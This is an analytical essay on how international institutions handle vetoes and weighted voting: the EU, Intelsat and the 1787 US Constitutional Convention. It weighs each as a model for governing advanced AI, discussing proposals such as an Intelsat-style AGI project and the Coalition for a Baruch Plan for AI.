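The Court of Justice laid the legal foundations in two small cases. In 1963 it let a Dutch transport company rely on the Community treaty in a Dutch court to challenge an import duty. The next year, in a case about an Italian lawyer's unpaid electricity bill, it held that Community law takes precedence over any conflicting national law. The judges inferred this principle, known as the supremacy of EU law, from the nature of the Community, because the treaties did not state it.

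National courts came to accept the supremacy of EU law in practice, though some reserve the right to refuse it in extreme cases. A national judge who is unsure what EU law requires can ask the Court of Justice and then apply its answer. In 1990, after receiving such an answer, the House of Lords stopped the British government from enforcing part of an Act of Parliament against Spanish-owned fishing boats. A government that wants to break EU law therefore usually has to defy its own judges, which is more politically damaging than ignoring a foreign tribunal.

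The Court can also fine governments. From 2021 it fined Poland €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary body for judges, and later halved the rate. In 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, over its treatment of asylum seekers. Both governments refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to them. This works because both countries receive more from the EU budget than they pay in. The threat would be weaker against Germany, the largest net contributor.

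Much of the compliance does not depend on penalties. Governments meet in the Council every week on dozens of subjects, and one that loses on fishing may need the same partners next month on farm subsidies. They usually bargain until nearly everyone can accept a text, and most laws that need only a majority pass with no votes against. Companies and voters also depend on access to the single market, so a government that resents a rule still has good reason to remain a member in good standing.

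These incentives failed over refugees. In September 2015 the Council decided by qualified majority to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voting against. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in court and lost. Hungary still took nobody, and the Czech Republic took twelve people. In 2020 the Court found that Hungary, the Czech Republic and Poland had broken EU law, but by then the scheme had expired. Courts and money had worked well for commercial rules, but they did not persuade governments that had promised their voters they would resist relocation.

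### Where the veto survives

*Beyond confederation* (2025), from the Brussels think tank EPC, lists the main fields in which any member state can still block a decision, including the EU's long-term budget, tax, foreign and security policy, the admission of new members and any extension of the EU's powers. It concludes that the Union is still a confederacy of states, with no federal government.

A change to the treaties needs every government's agreement and then ratification by every member. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed constitution in 2005, and the EU abandoned it. Irish voters rejected its replacement, the Lisbon Treaty, in 2008, and approved it the next year after the other governments gave guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion. Denmark had voted down an earlier treaty in 1992 and then obtained exemptions. Holdouts can thus win concessions, which the other states have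 found easier to grant than starting again.

The treaties also contain "passerelle" clauses, which let leaders move a subject from unanimity to majority voting without a new treaty. But every leader must agree, so any government can keep its veto.

### The frozen Russian assets

In 2022 the EU froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, most of it held by Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The freeze was a foreign-policy sanction, so all 27 states had to agree to renew it every six months, and a single refusal would have let Russia take its money back.

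Before December 2025, one government could have ended the freeze on Russian assets by refusing to renew it. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) explains how the Council removed that danger. Article 122 allows a qualified majority to adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when supplies run short. The Commission argued that returning the money would threaten Europe's economy, and the Council used the article to prohibit any transfer. The ban continues until the Council repeals it by qualified majority. The Council can do so once Russia has ended the war and paid reparations, and Russia's actions no longer pose a serious economic risk to the EU. The Commission must review the ban by 31 December 2026.

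Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the manoeuvre unlawful. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues in more legal detail that the freeze mainly serves foreign policy, and that calling it economic does not entitle the Council to avoid unanimity. The objection is serious because states ratified a treaty that kept their veto over foreign policy, and if a majority can relabel a sanction as an economic measure, that protection depends on the majority's restraint. Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta voted for the freeze but declared that it should set no precedent, and the European Parliament had no vote.

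EU leaders found it harder to agree on using the frozen money than on keeping it frozen, so they agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead. Agence Europe's *Maroš Šefčovič advocates acting without changing European treaties* notes that they used "enhanced cooperation", which lets some members act without the others, because they could not get unanimity. Orbán still held up the loan early in 2026 over an unrelated dispute about an oil pipeline.

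After Orbán lost power in April 2026, opponents of the veto saw an opportunity. Eleven states, including France and Germany, signed a letter asking governments to abstain instead of vetoing, to stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes, and to give substantial reasons if they oppose a move to majority voting. None of the Baltic states signed (Liboreiro, 2026, *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy*), and small countries often regard the veto as their last defence against larger ones. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026) doubts that it protects them, because small states that need goodwill elsewhere face pressure to give way, while large ones can insist.

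The governments have so far changed how often a veto can be used more than who holds it. In September 2026 they extended sanctions on people and organisations involved in Russia's war by three years, to September 2029, instead of the usual six months, according to the Council of the EU's *Ukraine's territorial integrity* (2026). The extension still needed unanimity, but a government that objects to the sanctions must now wait three years for its next chance to block a renewal.

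In October the Commission published proposals for admitting new members without changing the treaties. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) reports that a new member could lose its Council vote for serious backsliding. According to DTT-NET's *EU leaders task officials with shaping enlargement ‘proposals’* (2026), majorities would decide the intermediate steps of membership talks, but each state could still veto opening or concluding the talks. Leaders asked their governments to study the plan. The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no sign of a new approach to internal reform in the leaders' conclusions.

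### Leaving

Under Article 50, any member can leave for any reason. Its membership ends two years after it gives notice, unless the two sides agree on another date or all the governments extend the talks. British voters chose to leave by 52 per cent to 48 in June 2016, and the United Kingdom left in January 2020. The other members bargained hard over the terms but could not stop it from leaving.

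Britain's departure was slow and expensive. The government's forecasters expect it to reduce long-run productivity by about 4 per cent, and British companies must still follow EU rules on goods they sell in the EU, although Britain no longer votes on those rules. No other country has left since. By October 2026 officials in Brussels were asking how serious British talk of rejoining was, according to The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026). The costs of leaving a market discourage states from doing so, but similar costs might not stop a state from leaving a treaty if it thought its survival depended on a forbidden weapon. Two years' notice would at least give the other members more warning than the three months required by the NPT.

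### Could other states copy it?

The six founders had unusual advantages. American troops and the NATO alliance protected them from the Soviet Union and reassured France about a recovering Germany, so they could pool their heavy industry without staking their survival on one another. They were all democracies whose governments normally obeyed judges. The supremacy of European law depends on national courts, so it would mean little in a country whose ruling party controls them. The founders were also neighbours whose companies wanted to sell to each other's customers. Even so, 35 years passed between the coal and steel treaty and the Single European Act's general move to majority voting.

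A defender of the European model can answer that the institutions created several of these advantages. France and Germany had fought three wars in eighty years when Schuman made his proposal, and the High Authority was at work little more than two years later. Trade between the members grew rapidly after they joined. Greece, Portugal and Spain were dictatorships until the mid-1970s, and the hope of membership helped stabilize their new democracies. On this view, a few rivals can start without trust or a shared political culture, in one industry where each has something to gain. They can extend majority voting when they find that other countries' vetoes harm them more than their own vetoes help them.

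The reply is convincing about hostility and speed, since bitter enemies did quickly create a binding authority. It is weaker on security, because West Germany gained equality by accepting the High Authority, while a great power today has no occupation to escape. The founders also kept the most dangerous things under national control. Their defence treaty failed despite American protection, and Euratom's ownership of nuclear material did not extend to military uses. Defeat or occupation in the war had also weakened all six countries' attachment to sovereignty. Britain, which had suffered neither, declined to join them in 1950, entered in 1973 and left in 2020.

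## Intelsat: a satellite organisation run by weighted votes

The United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. A state's voting weight depended on how much of the system it paid for and used, whereas in the EU it depends partly on population. The United States, the only founder that could then launch a satellite, started with more than half the votes. In 1973 it accepted new terms under which the others could overrule it.

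### A company with a government mandate

The US government wanted a global network mainly for political reasons. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites and wanted a quick success. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) adds that the government wanted to stop AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building its own system. AT&T's design needed expensive ground stations and would have served mainly rich countries, but the government wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did.

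Congress compromised between public and private ownership. The Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, began work in February 1963 as a private company legally required to build a global system with other countries (COMSAT 1978). Telephone companies could hold half of its shares and the public the other half, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors.

The United States kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote per state. It negotiated with the Western Europeans, who bargained as a bloc, and it insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to them. The treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), opened for signature on 20 August 1964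 and entered into force the same day, because it needed only two governments to join.

### Sixty-one votes in a hundred

Each government either signed a second, commercial agreement itself or named a telephone authority or company to sign it. Comsat signed for the United States. Each signatory had a quota, a percentage that set its share of the estimated $200 million cost, its share of ownership and its number of votes on the governing committee. The negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

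The treaty's annex gave Comsat a quota of 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0. MacAskill and Hadshar put the American quota at 60.1 per cent, probably by transposing digits. They also report that it could never fall below about 50.5 per cent, which fits only the higher figure. Countries that joined later could take at most 17 per cent between them, and every founder's quota shrank in proportion to make room. That would have left Comsat with a majority of 50.6 per cent if it had started at 61.0, but only 49.9 per cent if it had started at 60.1.

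The committee tried to act unanimously. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary business, and Comsat alone held a majority. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more, including those on satellite types, budgets, large contracts, launches and charges. For these, the supporters had to hold at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, Comsat, or 73.5 in all. If 60 days passed without a decision, the margin fell to 8.5 for some choices about the first satellites, so 69.5 votes were enough.

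Suppose the committee had to approve a launch for the first global network, with every founder represented.

| In favour | Votes | At first (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
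| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

The lower margin equalled the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Western Europeans, with 30.5 votes, could delay such a decision for 60 days but could not stop it if those three countries voted with the United States. The United States could block any decision but needed at least two partners to pass major ones. In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

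Comsat also managed the system. It drafted the budgets, recommended satellite designs, ran the satellites and chose the contractors, though the committee had to approve contracts worth more than $500,000. The other members therefore depended on Comsat, the largest shareholder, for much of the information they needed to supervise it.

### Why the partners signed

The partners got access to a network years before they could have built one themselves. Comsat had ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, before the treaty opened for signature, and launched it in April 1965. By 1969 the system reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

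They also got a return on their money, because users' charges included payments to the owners in proportion to their quotas. Members could use inventions that came out of Intelsat's contracts for the system without paying royalties. Their companies could also bid for contracts. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written before a meeting in Rome in February 1964, listed this opportunity among the American objectives. It was worth less than the Europeans had hoped. By the early 1970s the United States supplied about half of Intelsat's capital but received about nine tenths of its spending.

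The Europeans considered threatening to set up a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology, and the United States made it hard for them to acquire it. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967) set out the President's policy on foreign requests for help, under which the United States could refuse to supply satellites, rockets, manufacturing methods or launches for any project inconsistent with a single global system. Europe did not have its own launcher for such satellites until Ariane flew in 1979. Each government joined Intelsat freely, but the United States had helped to make the alternatives worse.

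Finally, the terms were temporary. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted to renegotiate later, when they would be stronger. The American negotiators accepted this in exchange for control in the early years, when Intelsat would choose its basic technology. They got the technology they wanted most, satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator and can work with cheaper ground stations.

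### Renegotiation

The smaller UN members had also relied on a promise of later review, but the conference to carry it out was never held. The Intelsat promise was more specific. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, which it did in February 1969. But the interim agreement would last until a new one replaced it, so Washington could have kept its existing powers by refusing every proposal.

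Doyle and Miller's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), an internal American position paper, concluded that a permanent American veto was unobtainable. The United States had proposed that important decisions should need two thirds of the votes, which would have preserved its veto for as long as it held more than a third. The Europeans demanded that no group of one, two or three large members should be able to block or impose a decision. The paper suggested giving up the veto in return for a concession, such as a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager for some years. Doyle and Miller also preferred a ban on vetoes by a few members to a cut in American votes, because they expected that the United States could almost always find two or more allies on an important matter.

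The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) gave the Europeans what they had asked for. It entered into force in February 1973 and created a Board of Governors of about twenty, most of them representing the largest investors. Votes still followed use, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of them, and the others shared any excess equally. If the Board could not agree unanimously, a decision of substance could pass in either of two ways:

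- at least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it
- all the governors except three supported it, however few votes they had

On a Board of twenty, with the American governor at the 40 per cent limit, the United States needed the support of at least three other governors who together held 26.7 per cent of the votes to impose a decision. If it opposed a decision, the other nineteen governors had only 60 per cent, too little for the first route. But any seventeen of them could pass the decision by the second route, so the United States needed three allies to block something that all the other governors wanted.

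Comsat remained manager under a contract that ended six years after the agreement took effect, and Intelsat's own staff took over in 1979. This arrangement resembles the trade the American paper had suggested, though the treaty does not show whether anyone offered it in those terms.

The new agreement needed ratification by two thirds of the existing members, who together had to hold two thirds of the quotas. The United States held about half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the agreement. It consented because Intelsat had by then made the early technical choices, and because the United States still needed its partners. An international telephone call requires a ground station at each end, and any member could leave on three months' notice. A network that served only Americans would have been useless, and one that looked like an American monopoly would have had little value as propaganda.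 The permanent members of the Security Council have never needed the other members in quite this way.

Weighted voting can also give one member a veto without the rules naming that member. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial difficulty, gives its members votes mainly according to quotas that reflect the size of their economies. Changes to quotas and amendments to its founding treaty need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block them alone. In 2010 the members agreed on a reform that gave more weight to countries such as China, but it did not take effect until January 2016 because the US Congress withheld its approval for five years. Intelsat avoided such a veto by adding the second route, which counted governors regardless of their shares.

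### Intersputnik, competitors and privatisation

The Soviet Union had less to gain from Intelsat because most of its long-distance calls were domestic, and it did not join. In 1971 it founded Intersputnik with eight allied countries. Intersputnik remained small, even though it gave each member one vote, which should have appealed to governments that disliked American dominance. Most countries chose Intelsat, which could connect them to more places, despite its unequal votes. By the mid-1980s Intelsat had 110 member countries and carried about two thirds of transoceanic traffic, according to Pelton's *INTELSAT*.

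Joseph Pelton, who worked for the organisation, also reports that its various bodies took 95 per cent of their decisions by consensus. He attributes this to the questions being objective and technical. That is probably part of the explanation, but governments also have less reason to hold a vote when they know the likely result.

Intelsat had little power to stop members from building separate systems. Under the 1971 agreement, a member planning a separate international system had to consult the others about technical interference and economic harm to Intelsat, but they could only make recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt. Regional systems soon appeared in Europe, the Arab countries and South-East Asia. *INTELSAT* (Levy, 1975) already described how the single global agency had given way to several related organisations.

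The most serious challenge to Intelsat came from the United States, which had founded it. *The Great Satellite Shootout*, by Cowhey and Aronson, recounts how a small company called Orion, which had no satellites and no known customers, began a campaign by would-be competitors in March 1983. More than seventy countries sent Washington letters or diplomatic notes about the possibility of its approving private systems on its own. President Reagan allowed competition anyway in 1984. Although the other members could outvote the United States on Intelsat's budget, they could not stop it from licensing competitors.

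From 1988, fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone business, and the end of the Cold War removed the political motive. Wear, the organisation's general counsel, accepted in *INTELSAT* (1995) that the industry no longer needed government patronage. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. By then it had done what its founders wanted, so its privatisation is weak evidence against the voting system. But privatisation shows how a body held together by commercial advantage can lose its members' support once they can get the same service elsewhere.

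### An Intelsat for advanced AI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Earlier proposals usually followed the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI would probably have mostly commercial uses, so they think Intelsat, which sold a service and paid its investors, is a useful addition to those models.

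They argue that Intelsat gave the United States more than it could have achieved alone, even though it had the money and technology to proceed without partners. The United States kept primary control, while its allies gained technology and real influence over major decisions. A small founding group agreed on interim terms within two years of the 1962 Act and left the hardest questions for later. An AI project could begin in the same way, with a few close allies as full members and more limited access for others.

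MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AGI differs from communications satellites in several ways. It would matter far more to armed forces, so governments would be less willing to share it. Private companies do most of the development, whereas governments paid for much of the early satellite work. The United States also depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites, because Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and a Dutch company, ASML, makes machines needed to produce them. That could make a deal more attractive to Washington, but it could also lead the allies to hold out for better terms. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a promising design for an international AGI project if there is to be one, but they do not claim that such a project is desirable.

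The main difficulty is that Intelsat shared a benefit and forbade almost nothing. Members got telephone circuits, and a country that stayed out mostly hurt itself. MacAskill's later proposal, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, would require much more. He argues that most of the gains depend on the project having a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in fact, and preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. His design starts with a small group of democracies, gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, and bans the training of the most advanced systems outside the project. Intelsat's history offers little support for the ban, because its members could not stop even one another from building separate systems.

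A defender could answer that countries can be persuaded to accept restraint in return for shared benefits, as they were in the ozone treaty and to some extent in the NPT. If AGI were as valuable as its developers expect, even a small share of the benefits might persuade a country to give up its own programme. That seems plausible for a country with no realistic chance of building AGI, but less plausible for one that hopes to build it first.

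Outside rivals would also be a bigger problem for an AGI project than they were for Intelsat. Intelsat could ignore Intersputnik because a Soviet telephone network did no harm to anyone else's calls. If a badly controlled AGI could cause a catastrophe, a project without China might speed up the race it was meant to end. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but they expect a small group of allies to be much easier to form. The United States could try to deny outsiders the necessary technology, as it did with satellites in 1967. That policy worked for about a decade against allies who were also Intelsat members, but a determined rival would have more reason to find a way round it.

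The interim terms might not carry over to AGI either. In 1964 the United States agreed to give up influence later because it expected its lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar note that a government that expected AGI to widen its lead would have less reason to make that offer. Its partners would also have less reason to believe such an offer. The United States gave up its Intelsat veto while it still needed other countries' ground stations and customers. Partners in an AGI project would need similar leverage that lasted until the renegotiation, such as control over chip-making machines that the leader could not replace.

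## Constitutional conventions: Philadelphia in 1787 and proposals for the world

Intelsat's members could not replace its founding agreement without the consent of the largest member. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 faced a stricter rule, because all thirteen American states had to consent to any change in the Articles of Confederation. They ignored the rule and wrote a constitution that nine states could bring into force. Campaigners for a stronger world organisation have cited this precedent since the 1940s, and since 2023 a small campaign has proposed copying it for AI.

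### Thirteen vetoes

The Articles of Confederation, the states' first common charter, needed ratification by every state. Congress adopted them in November 1777, but Maryland held out until March 1781. Each state had one vote in Congress. Regular business needed seven votes, and important matters such as treaties and money needed nine, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Coercive Powers Amendment* (2015). Article XIII declared the union perpetual and allowed amendments only if every state legislature confirmed them.

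Congress had no power to tax. It paid for much of the war by printing money, and when that money lost most of its value, it had to ask the states for funds. In February 1781 it asked them for the right to levy a 5 per cent duty on imports to pay its debts. The Articles took effect less than a month later and turned this request into an amendment that all thirteen states had to approve, as the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (2024) explains. By the autumn of 1782 only Rhode Island had not agreed. Some Rhode Islanders feared that a Congress with its own income would no longer depend on the states. Others objected to paying speculators the full value of debts they had bought cheaply. The state's legislature refused in November, and Virginia withdrew its consent a month later.

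Congress tried again in April 1783. This time the duty would last no more than 25 years, and the states would appoint the collectors. The Center's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) reprints the resolution, which would take effect only after every state had agreed, and from which no state could then withdraw by itself. Rhode Island accepted in March 1786. But New York, which earned a large income from its own port duties, attached conditions that Congress would not accept, and the second proposal failed too.

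### Nine states out of thirteen

Delegates from five states met at Annapolis in September 1786 to discuss trade. They were too few to settle anything, so they called for a larger convention. Congress agreed to one, but only to revise the Articles of Confederation. Rhode Island's legislature refused three times to send anyone. Delegates from the other twelve states met in Philadelphia from May to September 1787, voted by state, and decided by simple majority to replace the Articles.

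Under Article VII, the new Constitution would take effect once nine states ratified it, but only "between the States so ratifying the Same". It would not bind the other four. The delegates also took the decision away from the state legislatures, which stood to lose power, and gave it to specially elected conventions in each state.

This broke Article XIII. James Madison, a delegate, defended it in *The Federalist*, arguing that it would be absurd to let a state with about a sixtieth of the people decide the fate of the other twelve. He also suggested that the states had broken the Articles so often that none was still bound by them, much as treaty law today lets parties end a treaty after a serious breach. The old Congress sent the text to the states, and all thirteen eventually ratified it, so nobody had to rule on whether the breach was legal.

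The delegates had also made large concessions to get the text accepted. Small states got as many Senate seats as large ones, and no amendment can take away a state's equal vote without its consent. Southern states could count three fifths of the people they enslaved towards their seats in the House of Representatives, and Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808.

Under the Articles, one state's refusal kept the old system in place for everyone, but under the Constitution's nine-state rule, a state that refused might find itself alone beside a union of its neighbours. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify on 21 June 1788. Virginia, which had about a fifth of the country's population, ratified four days later by 89 votes to 79, before the news had reached it. New York followed in July by 30 to 27. Calvin Johnson argues in *Impost Begat Convention* that the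 fight over the 1783 import duty had largely framed New York's debate. The Constitution did not legally need either Virginia or New York, but without them the union would have been in three pieces, and few people thought it could have lasted.

### The trade threat against Rhode Island

North Carolina's convention declined to ratify in 1788 because the Constitution had no bill of rights. The state ratified in November 1789, after Congress had proposed one.

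Rhode Island held out longest. In a March 1788 referendum, its voters rejected the Constitution by 2,714 to 238, although many supporters boycotted the vote. The Center's *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023) attributes the resistance mainly to debt. The farmers' party in power was paying off the state's war debts in paper money worth a fraction of its face value, and it opposed the Constitution until it had paid them off.

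The new government started work in March 1789 without Rhode Island, whose merchants might now have to pay duties as foreigners. By September the state had cleared its debt. In January 1790 its lower house, which had rejected seven motions for a ratifying convention, called one by 32 votes to 11, according to the Center's *Rhode Island Chronology, 1772–1790* (2023). The convention met in March and adjourned without deciding. On 18 May the US Senate voted 13 to 8 to pass a bill barring goods from Rhode Island and demanding money from the state, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Eleven days later Rhode Island ratified by 34 to 32. The House of Representatives then dropped the bill, as Teaching American History's *Debates over the Bill of Rights in the First Congress* shows.

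The margin was so narrow that the threat may well have decided the outcome. But the threat came after the state had cleared its debt and called a convention, when its government had already lost its main reason to refuse. Rhode Island also had less than 2 per cent of the country's people and depended on trade with its neighbours, much as South Korea depended on exports when it joined the ozone treaty.

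The states created the American union by voluntary ratification but made it permanent by force. The Constitution did not address whether a state could leave. When eleven southern states tried to in 1860 and 1861, the Union defeated them in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. In 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not leave without the consent of the others, except by revolution.

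### World federalism in the 1940s

After Hiroshima, many people concluded that the world needed a constitutional convention like Philadelphia's. In his bestseller *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), Emery Reves argued that wars would continue as long as sovereign states coexisted with no law above them. Albert Einstein supported the idea. In February 1947 several American groups merged to form the United World Federalists, and an international movement followed that summer.

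The world federalists took their central argument from the American founders. Alexander Hamilton had written that the great defect of the Confederation was that it made laws for states instead of individuals. States can enforce a law against another state only by pressure or war, but a court can try a person who breaks one. A world federation could therefore arrest a bomb-maker without fighting the bomb-maker's country. This would have avoided a weakness of the 1946 Baruch Plan, whose punishments fell on whole states. But it works only if a government lets foreign police in, and a government that is making the bombs itself will not do so.

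In 1946, 54 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the UN should become a world government controlling the armed forces of all nations, including their own. By 1949 the United World Federalists had almost 50,000 members, and about twenty state legislatures had endorsed the cause. That June more than a hundred members of the House, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to make a world federation a fundamental objective of American foreign policy, but Congress never adopted it.

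The movement could not agree on a method. Most American federalists wanted to amend the UN Charter, but any of the five permanent members could block an amendment. Others wanted to bypass governments. Henry Usborne, a British member of parliament, planned a convention in Geneva with one elected delegate for every million people. It met at the end of 1950, but Tennessee was one of the very few places that had officially elected delegates. A third group followed the journalist Clarence Streit, who wanted a union of democracies only and was prepared to leave out the Soviet Union.

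The Soviet position was clear by 1947, when four Soviet scientists told Einstein in an open letter that world government was a cover for American domination. The Korean War began in June 1950. Anti-communists attacked the federalists as disloyal, state legislatures withdrew their resolutions, and many members left. The earlier support had also been weaker than it looked. People could tell a pollster that a world government should control the army without committing to anything, and few politicians who signed the resolution used their influence to advance it.

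### Clark and Sohn's revised Charter

The most detailed plan appeared after the movement had declined. In 1958, Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer who had helped draft American conscription law, and Louis Sohn, a professor at Harvard, published *World Peace through World Law*, which rewrote the UN Charter article by article.

Their General Assembly would make binding laws on disarmament and peace. Seats would depend on population, within limits. In one version, each of the four most populous countries had 30 representatives and the smallest had one. An executive council without a veto would replace the Security Council. States would disarm over about a decade, all cutting their forces by the same proportion each year under inspection, until they had only police. A world force of several hundred thousand volunteers would deal with violators.

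Proportional cuts would have avoided a problem that defeated the 1946 plan, which required one side to open its territory before the other gave anything up. But Clark and Sohn required ratification by a large majority of nations, including all the major powers, because they saw no point in a disarmed federation with an armed great power outside it. This requirement restored each major power's ability to block the plan.

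No government adopted it, although the superpowers borrowed some of its language. In September 1961 the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, agreed on principles for general and complete disarmament, which included inspection and a UN peace force. Each government then submitted a draft treaty. They disagreed over whether inspectors could check the weapons a state still had or only the ones it destroyed, and soon turned to narrower agreements such as the NPT.

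### An assembly for AI

In March 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested the US Constitutional Convention as a "platonic ideal" of how to design the governance of AI. The Trustless Computing Association, a small non-profit in Geneva, took up the suggestion in *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (2023), which proposed a two-month assembly in Geneva in 2025. The association's founder, the Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi, turned the project into the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, announced in September 2024 and launched that December. The World Federalist Movement, which dates from 1947, was among the founding partners.

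Guerreschi and Roberto Savio set out the method in an essay calling for a worldwide counterpart to the Annapolis meeting. As few as seven varied states would recruit dozens more and call an assembly to draft a charter. No state would have a veto. The charter would become binding once 65 per cent of the participating states had ratified it. Among thirteen states, that would round up to nine, the number required in 1787. The assembly would have a mandate to create an organisation that could ban dangerous AI everywhere and run a shared laboratory costing at least $15 billion.

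The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* specified the voting rules. States' votes would depend mainly on population and economic output, with the weight of output falling to zero as literacy and internet access spread. Voters would elect 20 per cent of the delegates directly, and another 5 per cent would be ordinary people chosen at random. The United States and China could join at any time, but each country's membership would be suspended until the other joined, so neither would have to accept limits before its rival.

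In April 2024 the association wrote in its *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* that what was missing was "not political will but rather a better treaty-making process". It accepted that the five permanent members' approval might be essential, but in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* it called this approval "the end goal and not the starting-point".

By late 2024 the association required more than 50 states, with at least half of the world's population and output, to join before the assembly could be called, according to a later version of the *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*. The United States and China produce more than two fifths of world output at market exchange rates, so an assembly without them would have needed states that produce almost nine tenths of the rest. The design gave neither country a veto, but the assembly would have been very hard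 to convene without at least one of them.

### The turn to Washington and Beijing

The association hoped to recruit between three and seven states by the end of 2024 and up to 30 by November 2025. It met several ambassadors in Geneva, but the Coalition's 2026 lists include ten non-governmental organisations, some 40 advisers and no states.

In January 2025 the Coalition still rejected a treaty designed by the two leading powers. Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, warned that other states would refuse to comply with very strict bans that they had not helped to write. A year later, in an update on the Coalition's funding page, Guerreschi described a "major strategic pivot" from engaging many states to persuading people close to President Trump. Guerreschi wrote in *Persuading Trump of a Proper US-China-Led AI Treaty* (2026) that even if "100 nations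 sign a perfect treaty, it won't matter" unless the United States and China sign too.

Guerreschi considered Xi Jinping already sympathetic and so concentrated on Trump. By the autumn of 2026 the Coalition was holding private consultations in Washington and said it had working channels to four of the twelve people it most wanted to reach. It now described its purpose as "building the political will", though in 2024 it had said that political will was not missing.

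With this turn, the Coalition gives up most of the argument from Philadelphia. The 1787 method was attractive because willing states could start without the unwilling and draw them in later. If 100 ratifications achieve nothing without two particular states, either of those states can block the treaty by refusing to ratify, whatever threshold its charter sets. The Coalition is then in the same position as the American and Soviet negotiators of 1946. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian AI safety organisation, openly accepts this in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which begins with a council of the United States and China that decides by unanimous consensus.

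An assembly could still be useful after the two leaders agreed, because Guerreschi's warning of January 2025 remains sound and other states would have to enforce the bans too. The failure to recruit states is weak evidence against the idea, because the Coalition had raised only about $70,000 by late 2026, too little to fairly test whether fifty governments would join.

A reader who replied to *Persuading Trump* objected to the new plan, arguing that a leader who has rejected treaties will probably reject more, and that needing a great achievement does not make one likely. Guerreschi answered that vanity and trusted advisers could still sway Trump, and that nobody else was in a position to decide.

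### How far the analogy holds

The thirteen states had far more in common than today's governments do. Most of their leaders spoke English and knew English law, and many had served together in the army or in Congress. The states had just won a war as allies and already shared a weak legislature. None was a great power competing with the others. Britain and Spain still held territory on their borders, which gave them a reason to unite, while a world organisation has no outside enemy.

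Advocates answer that the states were less alike than they look in hindsight. The 2024 open call describes them as having "widely opposing political and religious views", and they disagreed bitterly over slavery, trade and western land. On this view, a shared danger matters more than a shared culture, and AI could be that danger. The correction is fair, but two rivals can fear the same danger and still fear each other more, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in 1946, when both feared nuclear war.

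The Coalition has also cited Switzerland, whose cantons adopted a federal constitution in 1848. A majority of cantons imposed it on those that voted against it, which went further than Philadelphia did. But most of the cantons that voted against it had lost a short civil war to the majority the year before.

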